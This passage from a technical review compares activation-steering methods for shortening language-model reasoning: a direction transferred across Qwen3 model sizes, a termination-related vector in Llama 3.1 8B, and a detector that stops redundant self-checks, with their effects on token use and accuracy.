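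Another of Li and colleagues' experiments weakens the case for curved paths. When they left out the extra push in the 1.5B model and used only the learned paths, FlowSteer averaged 5,615 tokens and 52.3% accuracy. SEAL, which applies a constant shift, did better on both measures.

### Does a direction transfer between models?

Models don't share the same coordinates, so Vitenko used a fitted linear map to carry N from Qwen3-1.7B to larger Qwen3 models. To fit the map, Vitenko ran the same text through both models and found the formula that best predicted one model's activations from the other's. The edit takes place at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens:

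h′ = h + α‖h‖N

At α = 1, the added vector is as long as the activation itself. Vitenko chose an α between 0.75 and 1.5 separately for each model. The table compares 400 ordinary MATH problems with 128 problems from mathematics competitions.

| Model | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy change, MATH | Tokens saved, competitions | Accuracy change, competitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.2% | −2.1 points | 14.1% | −7.0 points |
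| Qwen3-8B | 31.9% | −0.1 points | 11.1% | −3.2 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.2% | −0.6 points | 11.6% | −5.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.1% | −0.8 points | 22.5% | −5.6 points |

The savings on MATH are similar at every size, even though the largest model has over 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. Random directions sent through the same maps made the output longer, so the maps alone can't explain the savings. In the 8B and 30B models, N saved more than a difference-in-means direction built from the larger model's own activations. The Qwen3 models evidently share some structure that controls reasoning length, although the tests covered only one model family and only mathematics.

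The small losses on MATH are weak evidence that steering preserves accuracy, because the larger models already solved 98–99% of those problems. On competition problems, every model lost accuracy. Some of this loss could be damage from such strong steering, since the 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at these problems. But halving its steering strength only reduced its loss from 7.0 points to 5.6.

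For easy questions, a prompt that asks for concise solutions is a simpler alternative to N. On the full GSM8K test, the prompt reduced the 1.7B model's token use by 34.9% and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, while N reduced token use by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

### A direction for finishing

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, studied reasoning length by looking at how activations change as a solution nears its conclusion. They prompted three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to number their steps and mark the final answer, then recorded the activation just before each marker. Linear probes could distinguish the steps from one another and from the end of the reasoning.

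Sun and colleagues call the region near the end a termination-related subspace. They steer towards it with one vector per layer, the average activation before the answer marker minus the average before a step marker. The reasoning gets shorter when they add the vector and longer when they subtract it.

Length changed fairly steadily with strength up to about 0.8, and accuracy changed by only about one point up to 0.4. Beyond 0.8, the model began to repeat the same steps in a loop, so the extra text no longer contained any real reasoning. Such loops affected fewer than 1% of answers at strengths up to 0.5.

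This vector gives some control over when a model finishes, but finishing is different from overthinking. The solutions were short, typically about five steps, and the vector contrasts the end of a solution with its earlier steps, whether or not those steps were needed. In the version DeepSeek trained for reasoning, a probe identified the end with over 99% accuracy at the first layer. Activations there still depend mostly on the current token, so part of the signal may come from punctuation or line breaks.

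### Removing waste or shortening all reasoning?

To see whether steering could remove redundant checks while leaving useful ones alone, Vitenko studied 1,000 traces from Qwen3-1.7B and made the model answer before and after each episode of doubt. The answer was right both times in 41% of episodes, so the check appeared redundant. It changed from wrong to right in only 1.8%. In most of the rest, it stayed wrong, though some of those checks may have helped the model find the answer later.

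Vitenko then built one direction from redundant checks alone and another from useful ones. They were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.98–0.99. The direction from redundant checks also lowered accuracy about as much as N did. These directions capture checking in general rather than overthinking.

The activations do contain some information about which checks are useful. A probe could predict at a paragraph break whether a useful check was about to start, with an AUROC of 0.84. But when Vitenko switched steering off at breaks where the probe predicted a useful check, accuracy was no better than when steering was off at the same share of breaks, chosen at random, and steering shortened the reasoning less.

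Part of the problem may be that useful checks are rare. A probe with an AUROC of about 0.84 might detect 75% of useful checks and raise a false alarm for 25% of other episodes. If 1.8% of episodes are useful, only about one alarm in twenty would be correct.

Accuracy losses also grew with problem difficulty. When Vitenko steered the 1.7B model on MATH-500, accuracy didn't change on the easiest of the five levels but fell by 8.2 points on the hardest. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that reflection steering shortened long traces by a smaller proportion than short ones. Chance alone would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because a second attempt is likely to be shorter when the first was unusually long. Long traces therefore seem to contain more reasoning that is hard to remove.

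The best evidence of selective shortening comes from Wang and colleagues' detector, which stops the reasoning without steering it. They compared it with cuts that kept the same share of the reasoning but ignored its content. In two models, the detector raised accuracy by 0.3 to 9.5 points, while cuts at a fixed point lowered it by 5 to 15 points and random cuts by 7 to 20. All answers had a limit of 8,192 tokens, which favours any method that finishes early, but the comparison between cuts is fair because they kept the same share of the reasoning.

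An early version of the detector tended to treat any attempt after the first as unnecessary, because the first attempt was correct in 273 of its 284 training responses. Of 15 responses in which the model corrected its own mistake, the detector stopped ten too early. After Wang and colleagues added training examples in which a wrong attempt came before a correct one, it stopped only two too early.

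Stopping as soon as the answer looks settled is riskier. On 387 questions, Vitenko let the 1.7B model reason until it had given the same answer at four consecutive paragraph breaks. Returning that answer immediately lowered accuracy by 13.7 points compared with letting the model continue. Steering it along N as it continued shortened the remaining reasoning by 75% and changed accuracy by −0.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to +2.7).
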